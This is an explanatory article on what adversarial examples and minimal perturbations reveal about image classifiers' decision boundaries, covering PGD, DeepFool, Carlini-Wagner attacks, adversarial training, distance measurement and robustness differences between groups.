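# What adversarial examples and minimal counterfactual changes reveal about a classifier's decision boundary

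## Decision boundaries, adversarial examples and adversarial training

A classifier is a function that assigns every input to one class from a fixed list. Most research on decision boundaries uses neural networks that classify photographs. The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images in ten classes such as horse, frog and truck, with 10,000 of the images set aside for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue, so an image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, or a point in 3,072-dimensional space. The network uses these numbers to compute ten scores, called logits, one for each class. A last step turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order, and the classifier assigns the image to the class with the highest logit.

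Let $f_i(x)$ be the logit of class $i$ at input $x$. The boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ is the set of inputs where $f_i(x) = f_j(x)$ and no other class scores higher. The classifier predicts $i$ on one side of this boundary and $j$ on the other. Together, these pairwise boundaries form the decision boundary, which divides the input space into regions, one per class.

Nobody can see a decision boundary in 3,072 dimensions, and test accuracy gives little information about it because it only reflects which side of the boundary some thousands of points fall on. A more direct method, a boundary probe, starts at one input and searches for the shortest way across the boundary. It gives the length and direction of the crossing and the class on the far side. Psychologists have long studied human vision in a similar way, using optical illusions to learn how perception works from how it fails.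 Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, note that illusions were nicknamed "the psychologists' microelectrode" for this reason, and they expect small changes that fool a network to be useful in the same way.

### Distance to a boundary

The length of a change depends on the norm used to measure it. For a change $\delta = (\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n)$, the $\ell_2$ norm is its straight-line length, $\sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_n^2}$, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, $\max_k |\delta_k|$.

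Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. The customary limit on CIFAR-10, an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 8/255, therefore lets every colour value move by up to 8 of those steps, about 3% of the range. A mid-grey of 128 may end up anywhere from 120 to 136. On one pixel hardly anyone would notice, but the limit applies to all 3,072 numbers at once, and a change that uses it in full has an $\ell_2$ length of $\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$. (The usual $\ell_2$ limit on the same images is only 0.5.)

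When the boundary is flat, the distance to it has an exact formula. Take two classes whose logits are linear functions of the input, so that their difference is $f_i(x) - f_j(x) = w \cdot x + b$, with $w$ a list of weights and $b$ a constant. A change $\delta$ takes $x$ to the boundary when $w \cdot (x + \delta) + b = 0$, that is, when $w \cdot \delta = -(w \cdot x + b)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $|w \cdot \delta|$ is at most $\|w\|_2 \|\delta\|_2$. So no change shorter than

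$$\frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_2}$$

can reach the boundary, and a change of exactly this length reaches it only by running parallel to $w$.

Let $w = (3, 4)$, $b = -5$ and $x = (3, 4)$. Then $w \cdot x + b = 9 + 16 - 5 = 20$ and $w$ has length 5, so $x$ is $20/5 = 4$ units from the boundary. The unit vector along $w$ is $(0.6, 0.8)$, and moving 4 units from $x$ in the opposite direction gives the nearest boundary point, $(3 - 2.4,\ 4 - 3.2) = (0.6, 0.8)$. This point is on the boundary because $3 \times 0.6 + 4 \times 0.8 - 5 = 0$.

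The weights $w$ are also the gradient of the logit difference, the direction in which it rises fastest, so the shortest path to the boundary runs along the gradient. In a neural network, the gradient changes from place to place and the boundary curves, so the gradient at the starting image gives only a first estimate of the direction. But wherever the boundary is smooth, the shortest straight path still meets it at a right angle, along the gradient at the crossing point.

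The results above assume the $\ell_2$ norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm counts only the largest coordinate change, so every coordinate can move by that same amount without increasing the norm, each in whichever direction brings the point closer to the boundary. The distance becomes $|w \cdot x + b|$ divided by the sum of the absolute weights, here 20/7 ≈ 2.86, and the nearest point is $(1/7, 8/7)$. The direction also changes, from $(-3, -4)$ to $(-1, -1)$. Part of what a probe returns therefore depends on the choice of norm, and a reader should know which norm the researchers used before drawing conclusions from the direction.

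### Adversarial examples and how to find them

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that people still see the same class but the classifier gives a different answer. Goodfellow and colleagues made the best-known one, which Wiyatno and colleagues reprint, by adding a faint, static-like pattern to a photograph of a panda. The network GoogLeNet classified the original photograph correctly but classified the altered one as a gibbon with high confidence.

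"People see the same class" is hard to write as a formula, so researchers limit the norm of the change instead. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give the usual two conditions. For an input $x$ whose true class is $c^*$, the network must assign $x + \delta$ to a class other than $c^*$, and $\|\delta\|_p$ must not exceed a small radius $\epsilon$. Any wrong class will do in an untargeted attack, but in a targeted attack the attacker picks the class in advance and so explores the part of the boundary that leads to it, even when another part is closer.

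The standard search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It uses the loss, the number that training drives down, which is large when the network gives the true class a low probability. With the limit of 8/255 and the settings of Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, the method runs as follows:

1. Draw a random change with every coordinate between −8/255 and 8/255, and add it to the image.
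2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each of the 3,072 numbers it shows whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every number by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss. Only the sign of each gradient entry matters here.
4. Wherever the total change to a number now exceeds 8/255, cut it back to 8/255. This is the projection.
5. Return to step 2, until ten steps are complete.

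In symbols, with $S$ the set of permitted changes and $\alpha$ the step size,

$$\delta^{t} = \mathrm{proj}_{S}\big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L)\big).$$

Step 3 applies the $\ell_\infty$ rule from the worked example, moving every coordinate by the same amount, each in the direction that increases the loss. Ten steps of 2/255 could move a colour value 20/255 from its start, so the projection is needed to keep the change within the allowed limit. ("Descent" in the name refers to the negative of the loss, since the loss itself goes up.) A targeted version lowers the loss for the chosen class instead of raising it for the true one. With a single step, the method is essentially the one that produced the panda example.

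PGD looks for a crossing within a set distance, which is easier than finding the shortest crossing, but it can still fail. If some component of the network has flattened or scrambled the gradients so that they are useless, the search finds nothing even when the boundary is close. This problem is called gradient masking, and many defences that seemed robust because of it were later broken. Wiyatno and colleagues mention a group of them that one machine-learning conference accepted in 2018 and that other researchers circumvented shortly afterwards.

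### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training chooses the network's weights $\theta$ to make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training chooses them to make small the average of the worst loss within reach of each image:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

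Here $y$ is the true label and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the data. For each batch of images, PGD approximates the inner maximum, and the optimiser then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. Because this changes the weights, PGD has to search again on the next batch. Geometrically, the permitted changes fill a small cube around each image, and training succeeds to the extent that it keeps the boundary out of those cubes. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, one training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

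Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every permitted change. Researchers cannot check every point in the 3,072-dimensional cube of permitted changes, so they run strong attacks and count the images on which all of them fail. Salvatore and colleagues note that this gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may succeed on some of those images. Most papers use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and report results to RobustBench, a public leaderboard. RobustBench accepts only defences with generally non-zero gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop at prediction time, on the grounds that other defences often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the network much more robust.

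A standard network on the RobustBench list classifies 94.78% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 test images correctly but 0.00% under attack at 8/255, so the attack moves every correctly classified image across the decision boundary. An early network that Madry and colleagues trained against PGD scores 44.04% under attack. The best figure on the leaderboard is 73.71%, for a network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. Another entry, MeanSparse, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack until a stronger attack reduced this to 73.10%, but *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists the higher figure as the top score. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports 76.4%, but its network design hinders ordinary gradient attacks and was tested with a protocol devised for that design, so the figure does not belong in the same ranking.

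In March 2026, when the best networks classified about 74% of attacked images correctly, Salvatore and colleagues judged them still "nowhere near as robust as human vision". In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people classify about 90% of such images correctly, some 16 points more. They attribute the other 10% to images that the attack had altered so much that the original label no longer fitted. The comparison slightly favours people, because the attack optimised its images to fool a network, not people.

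Robust classifiers are also less accurate than standard ones on unperturbed images. Bunzel compared robust CIFAR-10 networks with standard ones, and for the 41 whose exact architecture has a published standard score, the robust version was on average 7.92 points less accurate. Adversarial training may remove something that helps standard classifiers make correct predictions.

### The data manifold

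Natural images occupy almost none of the space in which they lie. Draw 3,072 numbers at random and the result is coloured static, practically every time. Researchers therefore picture natural data as lying on or near a data manifold, a thin, curved, low-dimensional part of the input space. Salvatore and colleagues estimated its dimension for single CIFAR-10 classes in two ways. Their first measure, the participation ratio, starts from the variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ of the images along perpendicular axes of the data and computes

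$$\frac{(\sum_j \lambda_j)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

If all the variance were spread evenly over $k$ axes, the ratio would equal $k$. For natural images it is about 10. A second estimate, based on the distances from each image to its two nearest neighbours, is about 20. The neighbour method tends to underestimate, but even allowing for that, both figures are far below 3,072.

A change is on-manifold if it leads to another plausible natural image, as when the horse lowers its head or the light turns yellower. It is off-manifold if it leads away from anything a camera would record, as adding static does. Nearly all directions are off-manifold. If 20 directions out of 3,072 run along the manifold, a randomly chosen direction has on average less than 1% of its squared length there. This shows how little training constrains the boundary, since training and test images both lie near the manifold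 and the boundary can take almost any shape elsewhere without lowering accuracy. The arithmetic doesn't show where adversarial perturbations point, because they aren't random, but one explanation that Wiyatno and colleagues report is that they push inputs off the manifold.

### What a probe can reveal that accuracy hides

Suppose a classifier receives two measurements. The first is always 1 or −1, the second is always 0.1 or −0.1, and both always have the sign of the correct class. A classifier that uses only the sign of the first measurement and one that uses only the sign of the second will both score 100% on any test set drawn from the same source. They differ in the smallest change needed to reach the decision boundary. From the point (1, 0.1), that change is 1 unit along the first axis for the first classifier and 0.1 units along the second axis for the second. The size of the change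 shows how fragile the classification is, and its direction shows which measurement the classifier uses.

With ten classes, the class on the other side of the nearest boundary is also informative. A classifier may label two photographs of cats correctly even though the nearest boundary leads to "dog" for one and "truck" for the other, and the second case is more surprising.

We should expect this kind of hidden reliance, given how people train classifiers. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that standard training rewards accuracy alone, so a network will use any pattern that predicts the label, including a faint texture that predicts it as well as an animal's ears do. In their account, adversarial perturbations work by reversing non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label in natural images but that a small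 change can flip. Earlier accounts treated adversarial examples as a defect and blamed either rare pockets of misclassified inputs or networks that behave too much like linear functions. A short distance to the boundary is, on its own, compatible with either view, because a probe can find that the boundary lies 0.1 away along some pattern of pixels without establishing whether that pattern has anything to do with cats.

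## Measuring how far an input lies from the boundary

When the logits are linear, one division gives the distance to the boundary. The distance is harder to find in deep networks. Most image networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on a positive input and output zero for a negative one. As long as every unit stays in the same state, on or off, the network is linear and the same division works. But 100 units can have up to $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, combinations of states, and the nearest piece of boundary may occur under any of them.

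Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying the robustness of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no efficient algorithm can compute the exact distance unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, under the same assumption, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of roughly $\ln n$ of the true $\ell_1$ distance (the sum of the absolute changes) for every network of $n$ neurons. For 10,000 neurons, $\ln n$ is about 9. Both are worst-case results, and a particular network may be easier.

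### Upper and lower bounds

Researchers bound the distance to the boundary from above and below. An attack that changes the classifier's answer must have crossed the boundary, so the length of its change is an upper bound on the distance. A weak attack gives a loose upper bound, but still a valid one. A certificate is a proof that no change up to some length alters the answer, so that length is a lower bound. If the best attack needs a change of 0.5 and a certificate covers 0.2, the distance is between 0.2 and 0.5. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, noted that proofs are sound but much harder to obtain in practice than attacks.

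In small networks, the upper and lower bounds on the distance can meet. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes a method that shrinks the search radius until a solver, Reluplex, proves that no adversarial example remains inside it. The last example found is then the closest one. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) applied this method to ten images from MNIST, a set of small greyscale handwritten digits, with nine target classes for each image. Some of the searches ran out of time even at this scale.

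Randomised smoothing provides a certificate that works for large networks, but the certificate applies to a smoothed classifier, which averages the original network's answers over many noisy copies of the input. The method calculates a radius within which the smoothed classifier's answer almost certainly stays the same. The original network's boundary may be closer than this radius. For this reason, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), who used the radius as a stand-in for the lower bound in *Fairness Through Robustness*, warned against reading too much into comparisons with attack distances.

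### DeepFool step by step

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, turned the flat-boundary formula into a fast attack. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current point, steps to where the boundary would be if that were true, and repeats. For two classes separated by the sign of a single function $f$, the step from the point $x_i$ is

$$r_i = -\frac{f(x_i)}{\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_2^2}\,\nabla f(x_i).$$

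Take $f(x) = x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1$, whose boundary is a circle of radius 1, and start from (2, 0). The true distance is 1. The second coordinate stays at zero throughout, and the first changes as follows:

| First coordinate | $f$ | Length of gradient | Step = $f$ / length | New first coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 1.25 | 0.5625 | 2.5 | 0.225 | 1.025 |
| 1.025 | 0.0506 | 2.05 | 0.0247 | 1.0003 |

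The points approach the circle but never cross it, so the classifier's label doesn't change. DeepFool deals with this by multiplying the total change by 1.02. Three steps add up to 0.9997, and the overshoot increases that to 1.0197. This puts the final point, (0.9803, 0), inside the circle, but makes the estimated distance about 2% too long.

With more than two classes, each wrong class has its own boundary with the original class $c$, and DeepFool has to choose one at every step:

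1. For every other class $k$, compute the logit difference $f_k(x_i) - f_c(x_i)$ and its gradient, $w_k = \nabla f_k(x_i) - \nabla f_c(x_i)$.
2. Estimate the distance to each boundary and pick the class $l$ with the smallest value:
$$l = \arg\min_{k \neq c} \frac{|f_k(x_i) - f_c(x_i)|}{\|w_k\|_2}$$
3. Step to that linearised boundary:
$$r_i = \frac{|f_l(x_i) - f_c(x_i)|}{\|w_l\|_2^2}\, w_l$$
4. Repeat from the new point until the classifier's answer changes, then apply the overshoot to the sum of all the steps.

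The class chosen in step 2 may not be the one with the second-highest logit. A class that trails by 1 where the gradient has length 2 is an estimated 0.5 away, while a class that trails by 2 where the gradient has length 10 is an estimated 0.2 away. For $\ell_\infty$ distances, DeepFool uses the $\ell_\infty$ version of the flat-boundary formula.

The circle is an easy case because its gradient always points straight away from the centre. On the ellipse $x_1^2 + 4x_2^2 = 4$, starting from (3, 2), DeepFool's steps curve and converge to about (1.96, 0.20), which is 2.08 from the start. The nearest boundary point is (1.73, 0.51), at a distance of 1.96. DeepFool's distance is 6% too long even before the overshoot, and more steps won't help because the method stops at the first boundary point it reaches. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that the method is greedy and is not guaranteed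 to find the minimum.

DeepFool was still a large improvement in 2015. On one CIFAR-10 network, its changes averaged 2.3% of the image's length as a vector, against 12% for the single-step sign attack that produced the panda example. This comparison exaggerates the gap because the single-step attack used one step size for the whole test set, large enough to fool 90% of the images, so most images received a bigger change than they needed. An older optimisation method averaged 2.4% but took more than 50 seconds per image, compared with 1.1 seconds for DeepFool. For GoogLeNet on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, DeepFool's average was 0.19%.

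### Searching for a shorter change

Carlini and Wagner's attack is slower and minimises the length directly. In its $\ell_2$ version it looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot g(x+\delta), \qquad g(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} f_i(x') - f_t(x'),\ 0\Big),$$

where $t$ is the target class. The penalty $g$ is positive while some other class outscores the target and zero once the target has caught up. The constant $c$ weighs the penalty against the length. If $c$ is too small, the cheapest solution is to stay put and pay the penalty. If it is too large, the search rushes across the boundary by the steepest route and ignores the length. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but the changes grew longer.

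Carlini and Wagner therefore ran a binary search for the smallest $c$ for which the attack succeeds. They tried 20 values with 10,000 optimisation steps each, or 200,000 gradient computations for one image and one target. The PGD attack in the previous section used ten. To estimate the boundary distance, a researcher runs the attack once for each wrong class and keeps the smallest perturbation.

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes the method as a stronger and more computationally demanding benchmark than the single-step attack. *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm* (2020) shows a sensible way to measure distance to the boundary with it, using settings at which extra iterations no longer make the changes smaller. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, this gave an average $\ell_2$ distance of 0.42 over 1,000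 correctly classified test images.

PGD can also measure distance if the researcher varies its limit on perturbation size. Suppose it finds an adversarial example at 8/255 and fails at 4/255, then succeeds at 6/255 and fails at 5/255. The upper bound on the distance is 6/255, or less if the perturbation found at that limit is smaller. The failure at 5/255 doesn't establish a lower bound, because a better attack might have succeeded there.

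### What spoils a measurement

Gradient-based attacks need a gradient, which may be almost zero far from the boundary. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) encountered this problem in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, when they used the single-step attack to estimate how much boundary surface a network has. In networks trained well past their best test loss, inputs away from the boundary increasingly had tiny loss gradients, and the computer returned many of these as exactly zero. The attack uses the sign of the gradient to move an input, so an input with zero gradient doesn't move. Wiyatno and colleagues count vanishing gradients as a form of gradient masking, which in this case arose without any attempt to build a defence.

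The cause is the conversion of logits into probabilities. With two classes and a logit gap of $d$, the usual loss has a gradient proportional to $1/(1+e^d)$, which is about two billionths at $d = 20$, even though the logits themselves may still be changing substantially. For a penalty built on probabilities, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example, so no single value of $c$ works along the whole path. Across the seven penalties they compared, the quality of the results varied by a factor of three, and the penalty $g$ above, which uses logits, was the most effective.

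DeepFool has the same weakness if it uses probabilities rather than logits. Suppose the logit gap is 5 and shrinks by 1 for every unit of distance, so the boundary is 5 units away. Linearising the difference between the two probabilities gives a first step of $\sinh 5 \approx 74$ units.

A search can also stop at a boundary point that is closer to the input than the boundary points around it but not the closest overall, as DeepFool did on the ellipse. Carlini and Wagner restart their attack from random points around the image, no farther away than the best adversarial example so far. Restarting makes this error less likely but can't rule it out, and checking that extra iterations no longer find a closer point can't rule it out either.

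An inaccurate estimate of distance to the boundary can even get the direction of a change in robustness wrong. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 network some extra training on single-step adversarial examples and tracked its robustness with both the single-step attack and DeepFool. The single-step estimates overstated the effect of the training and did not show a loss of robustness in the first extra epoch (one pass through the training data) that DeepFool's estimates showed.

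The norm used to report a change must also match the one the attack minimised. In the previous section's example, the shortest $\ell_2$ change was (−2.4, −3.2). Its $\ell_\infty$ norm is 3.2, but the $\ell_\infty$ distance to the boundary was only 2.86. The $\ell_\infty$ norm of a change found by an $\ell_2$ attack is still a valid upper bound on that distance, but it is looser than necessary.

### Distance during training

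Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, ran DeepFool after every epoch to test whether training pushes the boundary away from the training images. Their main example is a convolutional network trained for 40 epochs on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. At each epoch they averaged the distances to the boundary for 1,000 random training images and 1,000 random test images. Where DeepFool failed, they added random noise and tried again.

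Before training, the images lay very close to the boundary. The average distance jumped in the first epoch, then fell, steeply at first and more slowly later. It kept falling after the error rate had become low. Training and test images were about equally far from the boundary. Overfitting probably doesn't explain the decline, since the distance shrank while the test error was still improving.

The researchers then replaced half of each training batch with PGD adversarial examples. The average distance stayed fairly high, declining only slightly. On MNIST it rose during adversarial training and ended nearly twice as large as after standard training. The architectures were the same, so a lack of capacity can't explain the standard networks' short distances either.

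Misclassified images lay much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones under both kinds of training, and their distance to it shrank as training went on. Mickisch and colleagues suggest that the boundary moves towards misclassified images because the loss penalizes errors. When the boundary passes such an image, the image is then classified correctly but with a very small margin, which lowers the average margin of correctly classified images. They say this explains only part of the decline in that average.

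The evidence comes from small networks on easy images. The team also claims the pattern for CIFAR-10 in the abstract, but defers those results to a later version in an appendix note, and had not checked DeepFool's accuracy against stronger attacks or certificates. They describe DeepFool as linearising probabilities. If their code did this, rising confidence would tend to lengthen the distance estimates over time, so this error probably didn't cause the decline.

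Three years later, *Not So Robust After All* (Garaev, Rasheed and Khan, 2023) reported CIFAR-10 figures for fully trained networks, using DeepFool on two sizes of a standard architecture, ResNet18 and ResNet50. Its adversarial training used five PGD steps for ResNet18 and 20 for ResNet50.

| Network | Training | Mean $\ell_2$ distance | Mean $\ell_\infty$ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | standard | 0.179 | 0.023 |
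| ResNet18 | adversarial, $\ell_2$ | 0.659 | 0.082 |
| ResNet18 | adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.102 | 0.014 |
| ResNet50 | standard | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| ResNet50 | adversarial, $\ell_2$ | 1.373 | 0.162 |
| ResNet50 | adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 1.18 | 0.303 |

For ResNet50, adversarial training moved the boundary about seven or eight times farther away in the $\ell_2$ norm. With standard training, the distance is so small that rounding to whole colour values could undo the attack. An $\ell_2$ change of 0.18, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, shifts each by less than 1/255, the step between adjacent colour values. When rounding spoiled an adversarial example, Carlini and Wagner repaired it by adjusting one pixel value at a time.

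In the table, ResNet18 with $\ell_\infty$ training appears to have a closer boundary than the standard ResNet18, yet under an $\ell_\infty$ PGD attack it classified 57% of the images correctly and the standard network only 7%. Garaev and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt DeepFool, but a distance at which the network's answer changes can't be shorter than the distance to the boundary. If DeepFool really changed the network's answers at the distances in the table, the PGD test missed many crossings and the network is less robust than 57% suggests. The other possibility is a measurement error.

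The value of 0.303 for ResNet50, by contrast, looks too large. It would let every colour value move by up to 77 steps out of 255 without changing the network's answer, but when the researchers attacked the same network with PGD at a limit of 0.25, only 5.2% of its answers were still correct. Perhaps the last column gives the largest coordinate of changes that DeepFool minimised in the $\ell_2$ norm. I trust the broad gap between the standard and adversarially trained ResNet50s more than any single $\ell_\infty$ figure in the table.

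### Differences between groups of people

An average can hide large differences between the people in the images. Nanda and colleagues illustrate this with an invented classifier that is 100% accurate on two subgroups, although a change of a given size can flip 70% of one and only 30% of the other. They call such a gap robustness bias. To look for it in real data, they computed for each group $P$ the share of its images that the network classifies correctly and that lie farther than $\tau$ from the boundary:

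$$\hat I_P(\tau) = \frac{|\{x \in P : d(x) > \tau \text{ and the prediction is correct}\}|}{|P|}$$

Nanda and colleagues plotted this share for all values of $\tau$ and compared the area under the curve with the area for everyone outside the group. Their data included two sets of face photographs, Adience and UTKFace. On UTKFace the networks had to predict a person's age group, a task that they consider flawed and used only for demonstration.

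Across five common network architectures, UTKFace images labelled "Black" and images of people aged 40 to 60 tended to lie closer to the boundary than the rest. Images labelled "Asian" and those of children under 15 tended to lie farther away. For other groups, such as people aged 15 to 25, the result depended on the architecture. The researchers conclude that both the data and the model contribute to these differences.

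They also tested their methods for estimating distance to the boundary. Logistic regression has flat boundaries, so they could compute its distances exactly for 151 groups, defined by class or by a personal attribute, in five datasets. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack each matched the exact calculation on whether a group was more or less robust than the rest in 125 cases (83%). Randomised smoothing matched it in 101 (66.9%). DeepFool's 83% is surprisingly low, because its first step should be exact for a linear model. On the five neural networks, the two attacks agreed in 708 of 755 comparisons (94%), but two attacks that follow similar gradients can share errors.

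The measure also mixes accuracy with distance from the boundary. At $\tau = 0$ the share $\hat I_P$ is practically the group's accuracy, so a group that the network often misclassifies starts with a lower curve even if its correctly classified images are just as far from the boundary as those of other groups. Dividing by the number of correctly classified images would separate the two effects.

Later work suggests that equalising accuracy between groups may not equalise their distance from the boundary. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) analyses classifiers that must meet a fairness constraint, which narrows the gap in accuracy between groups. In its theoretical model, a strong enough constraint pushes the boundary towards the group whose data vary least and reduces the average distance over all the samples, so a classifier can become easier to fool as its error rates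 become fairer.

### What a distance leaves out

An unrestricted distance to the boundary is a single number, so it doesn't show which features the attack altered among an image's 3,072 pixel values. Two photographs of cats may both lie 0.18 from the boundary, even though a slight change around the ears alters the classifier's answer for one and faint static across the background alters it for the other. Researchers can narrow down which changes matter by measuring distances within chosen subspaces or frequencies.

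## The shape of the boundary around an input

An attack changes a standard CIFAR-10 network's classification with a perturbation of length about 0.18, while random noise many times longer usually does not. A nearly flat boundary is enough to explain the difference.

Suppose that the boundary near an image is flat and lies at distance $r$, and let $n$ be the unit vector that points straight at it. A step of length $t$ along another unit vector $u$ brings the image closer by only $t\,(u \cdot n)$, so the path meets the boundary at $t = r/(u \cdot n)$. (If $u \cdot n$ is negative, the opposite direction meets it instead.) To see how large $u \cdot n$ is for a random direction, choose the axes so that $n$ is the first one. Then $u \cdot n$ is the first coordinate of $u$. The squares of all $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages $1/d$. The typical size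 of $u \cdot n$ is therefore $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the typical distance to the boundary in a random direction is

$$t \approx r\sqrt{d}.$$

For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt{d} = \sqrt{3072} \approx 55$, so a boundary at distance $r = 0.18$ in the worst direction is about 10 away in a random one. This is a rough scale, and half of all random directions need more than $82r$. Noise of length $r\sqrt{d}$ changes each of the $d$ colour values by about $r$. Random noise must therefore change each value by about 0.18, or 46 of the 255 steps, to reach the boundary, and anyone would notice a change that large.

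Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, made this argument rigorous and extended it to an attacker who can move freely within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions. On average the subspace contains a share $m/d$ of the squared length of $n$, so the shortest crossing inside it should be about $r\sqrt{d/m}$ long. Their bounds on its length $r_S$ are

$$0.875\sqrt{\zeta_1}\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\; r \;\le\; r_S \;\le\; 1.45\sqrt{\zeta_2}\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\; r,$$

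where $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ depend on $m$ and on the chance of failure that one accepts. With 50 random directions to work with, an attacker on CIFAR-10 needs a change about 7.8 times the minimum. The bounds also hold for nonlinear classifiers, provided that the boundary's curvature is small enough.

### Counting the directions that reach the boundary

The same geometry limits how many perpendicular directions can lead to a flat boundary within a given distance. If a direction reaches the boundary at distance $R_i$, the cosine of its angle with $n$ is $r/R_i$. For mutually perpendicular directions the squares of these cosines add up to at most 1, so

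$$\sum_i \left(\frac{r}{R_i}\right)^2 \le 1,$$

and at most $(R/r)^2$ such directions can cross within distance $R$.

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) uses a version of this result, with the gradient of the loss in place of $n$, to build the largest possible set of mutually perpendicular attack directions, all at the same acute angle to the gradient. For a fully connected network on MNIST digits, with changes of $\ell_2$ length up to 5, the method found 44 successful directions per image on average, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images.

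About 25 of the 44 directions also fooled a second, deeper network that the attack had never used. The often-quoted estimate that adversarial examples span about 25 dimensions comes from this result. Random changes of length 5 within the spanned space fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. For a pair of convolutional networks, the counts were much lower: 15 directions fooled the first network, and 2 of those also fooled the second.

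The estimate depends heavily on the length limit. Near a flat boundary, halving the limit cuts the number of directions to a quarter. A limit of 5 is large for MNIST, since in the same study moving an image about 4 towards the nearest test digit of another class changed a logistic regression classifier's prediction. A flat boundary with a single sensitive direction can produce all 44 directions if it lies within $5/\sqrt{44} \approx 0.75$ of the image, so they do not amount to 44 separate weaknesses.

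Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) raise another objection in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. Tramèr and colleagues clipped pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 before showing the altered images to the network, which can change the directions of the alterations. Take a two-pixel image (0.8, 0.5) and the perpendicular changes (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). After clipping, the changes become (0.2, 0.5) and (0.2, −0.5), which are no longer perpendicular. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST images, no pair of directions was still exactly perpendicular. The objection is fair, but it doesn't by itself show that 25 is too high, since directions can span 25 dimensions without being perpendicular.

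### Fifty perpendicular directions

Paiton and colleagues built their own search to respect the pixel limits from the start. For each image it works greedily:

1. Find the shortest change that makes the network misclassify the image and keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1.
2. Find the shortest such change perpendicular to the first.
3. Continue, keeping each new change perpendicular to all earlier ones, until there are 50.

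Each search minimises a weighted sum of the change's length and the reciprocal of the loss, and a binary search sets the weight. As with other attacks, the lengths found are upper bounds on the length of the smallest change that would work. The main experiments used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, that the networks classified correctly. The networks were a ResNet-50 and a much larger WideResNet-70, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version.

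If the boundary were flat, this search would find only one direction. The first change would be perpendicular to the boundary, so any direction perpendicular to that change would run parallel to the boundary and never reach it. With ten classes, an image has nine boundaries with other classes, and if all nine were flat, the search would find at most nine directions (leaving aside the pixel limits). It found all 50 for each of the 100 images, so the boundary must curve, or belong to logits that are far from linear.

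Paiton and colleagues report how accuracy falls as they move the images along the first ten directions. Dividing their figures for ResNet-50 by its accuracy on unperturbed images gives the percentage of the 100 images whose boundary lies within each distance.

| Training | $\ell_2$ distance | 1st direction | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 0.1 | 46% | 34% | 17% | 12% |
| standard | 0.25 | 98% | 95% | 92% | 89% |
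| adversarial | 0.5 | 28% | 7% | 4% | 4% |
| adversarial | 1 | 60% | 40% | 28% | 19% |
| adversarial | 2 | 97% | 94% | 85% | 81% |

For 89 of the 100 images, the standard network's boundary is within 0.25 even in the tenth direction. Adversarial training moves it several times farther away in every direction listed. (The abstract can be read as saying that adversarial training shortens the distances, but the measurements show the opposite.)

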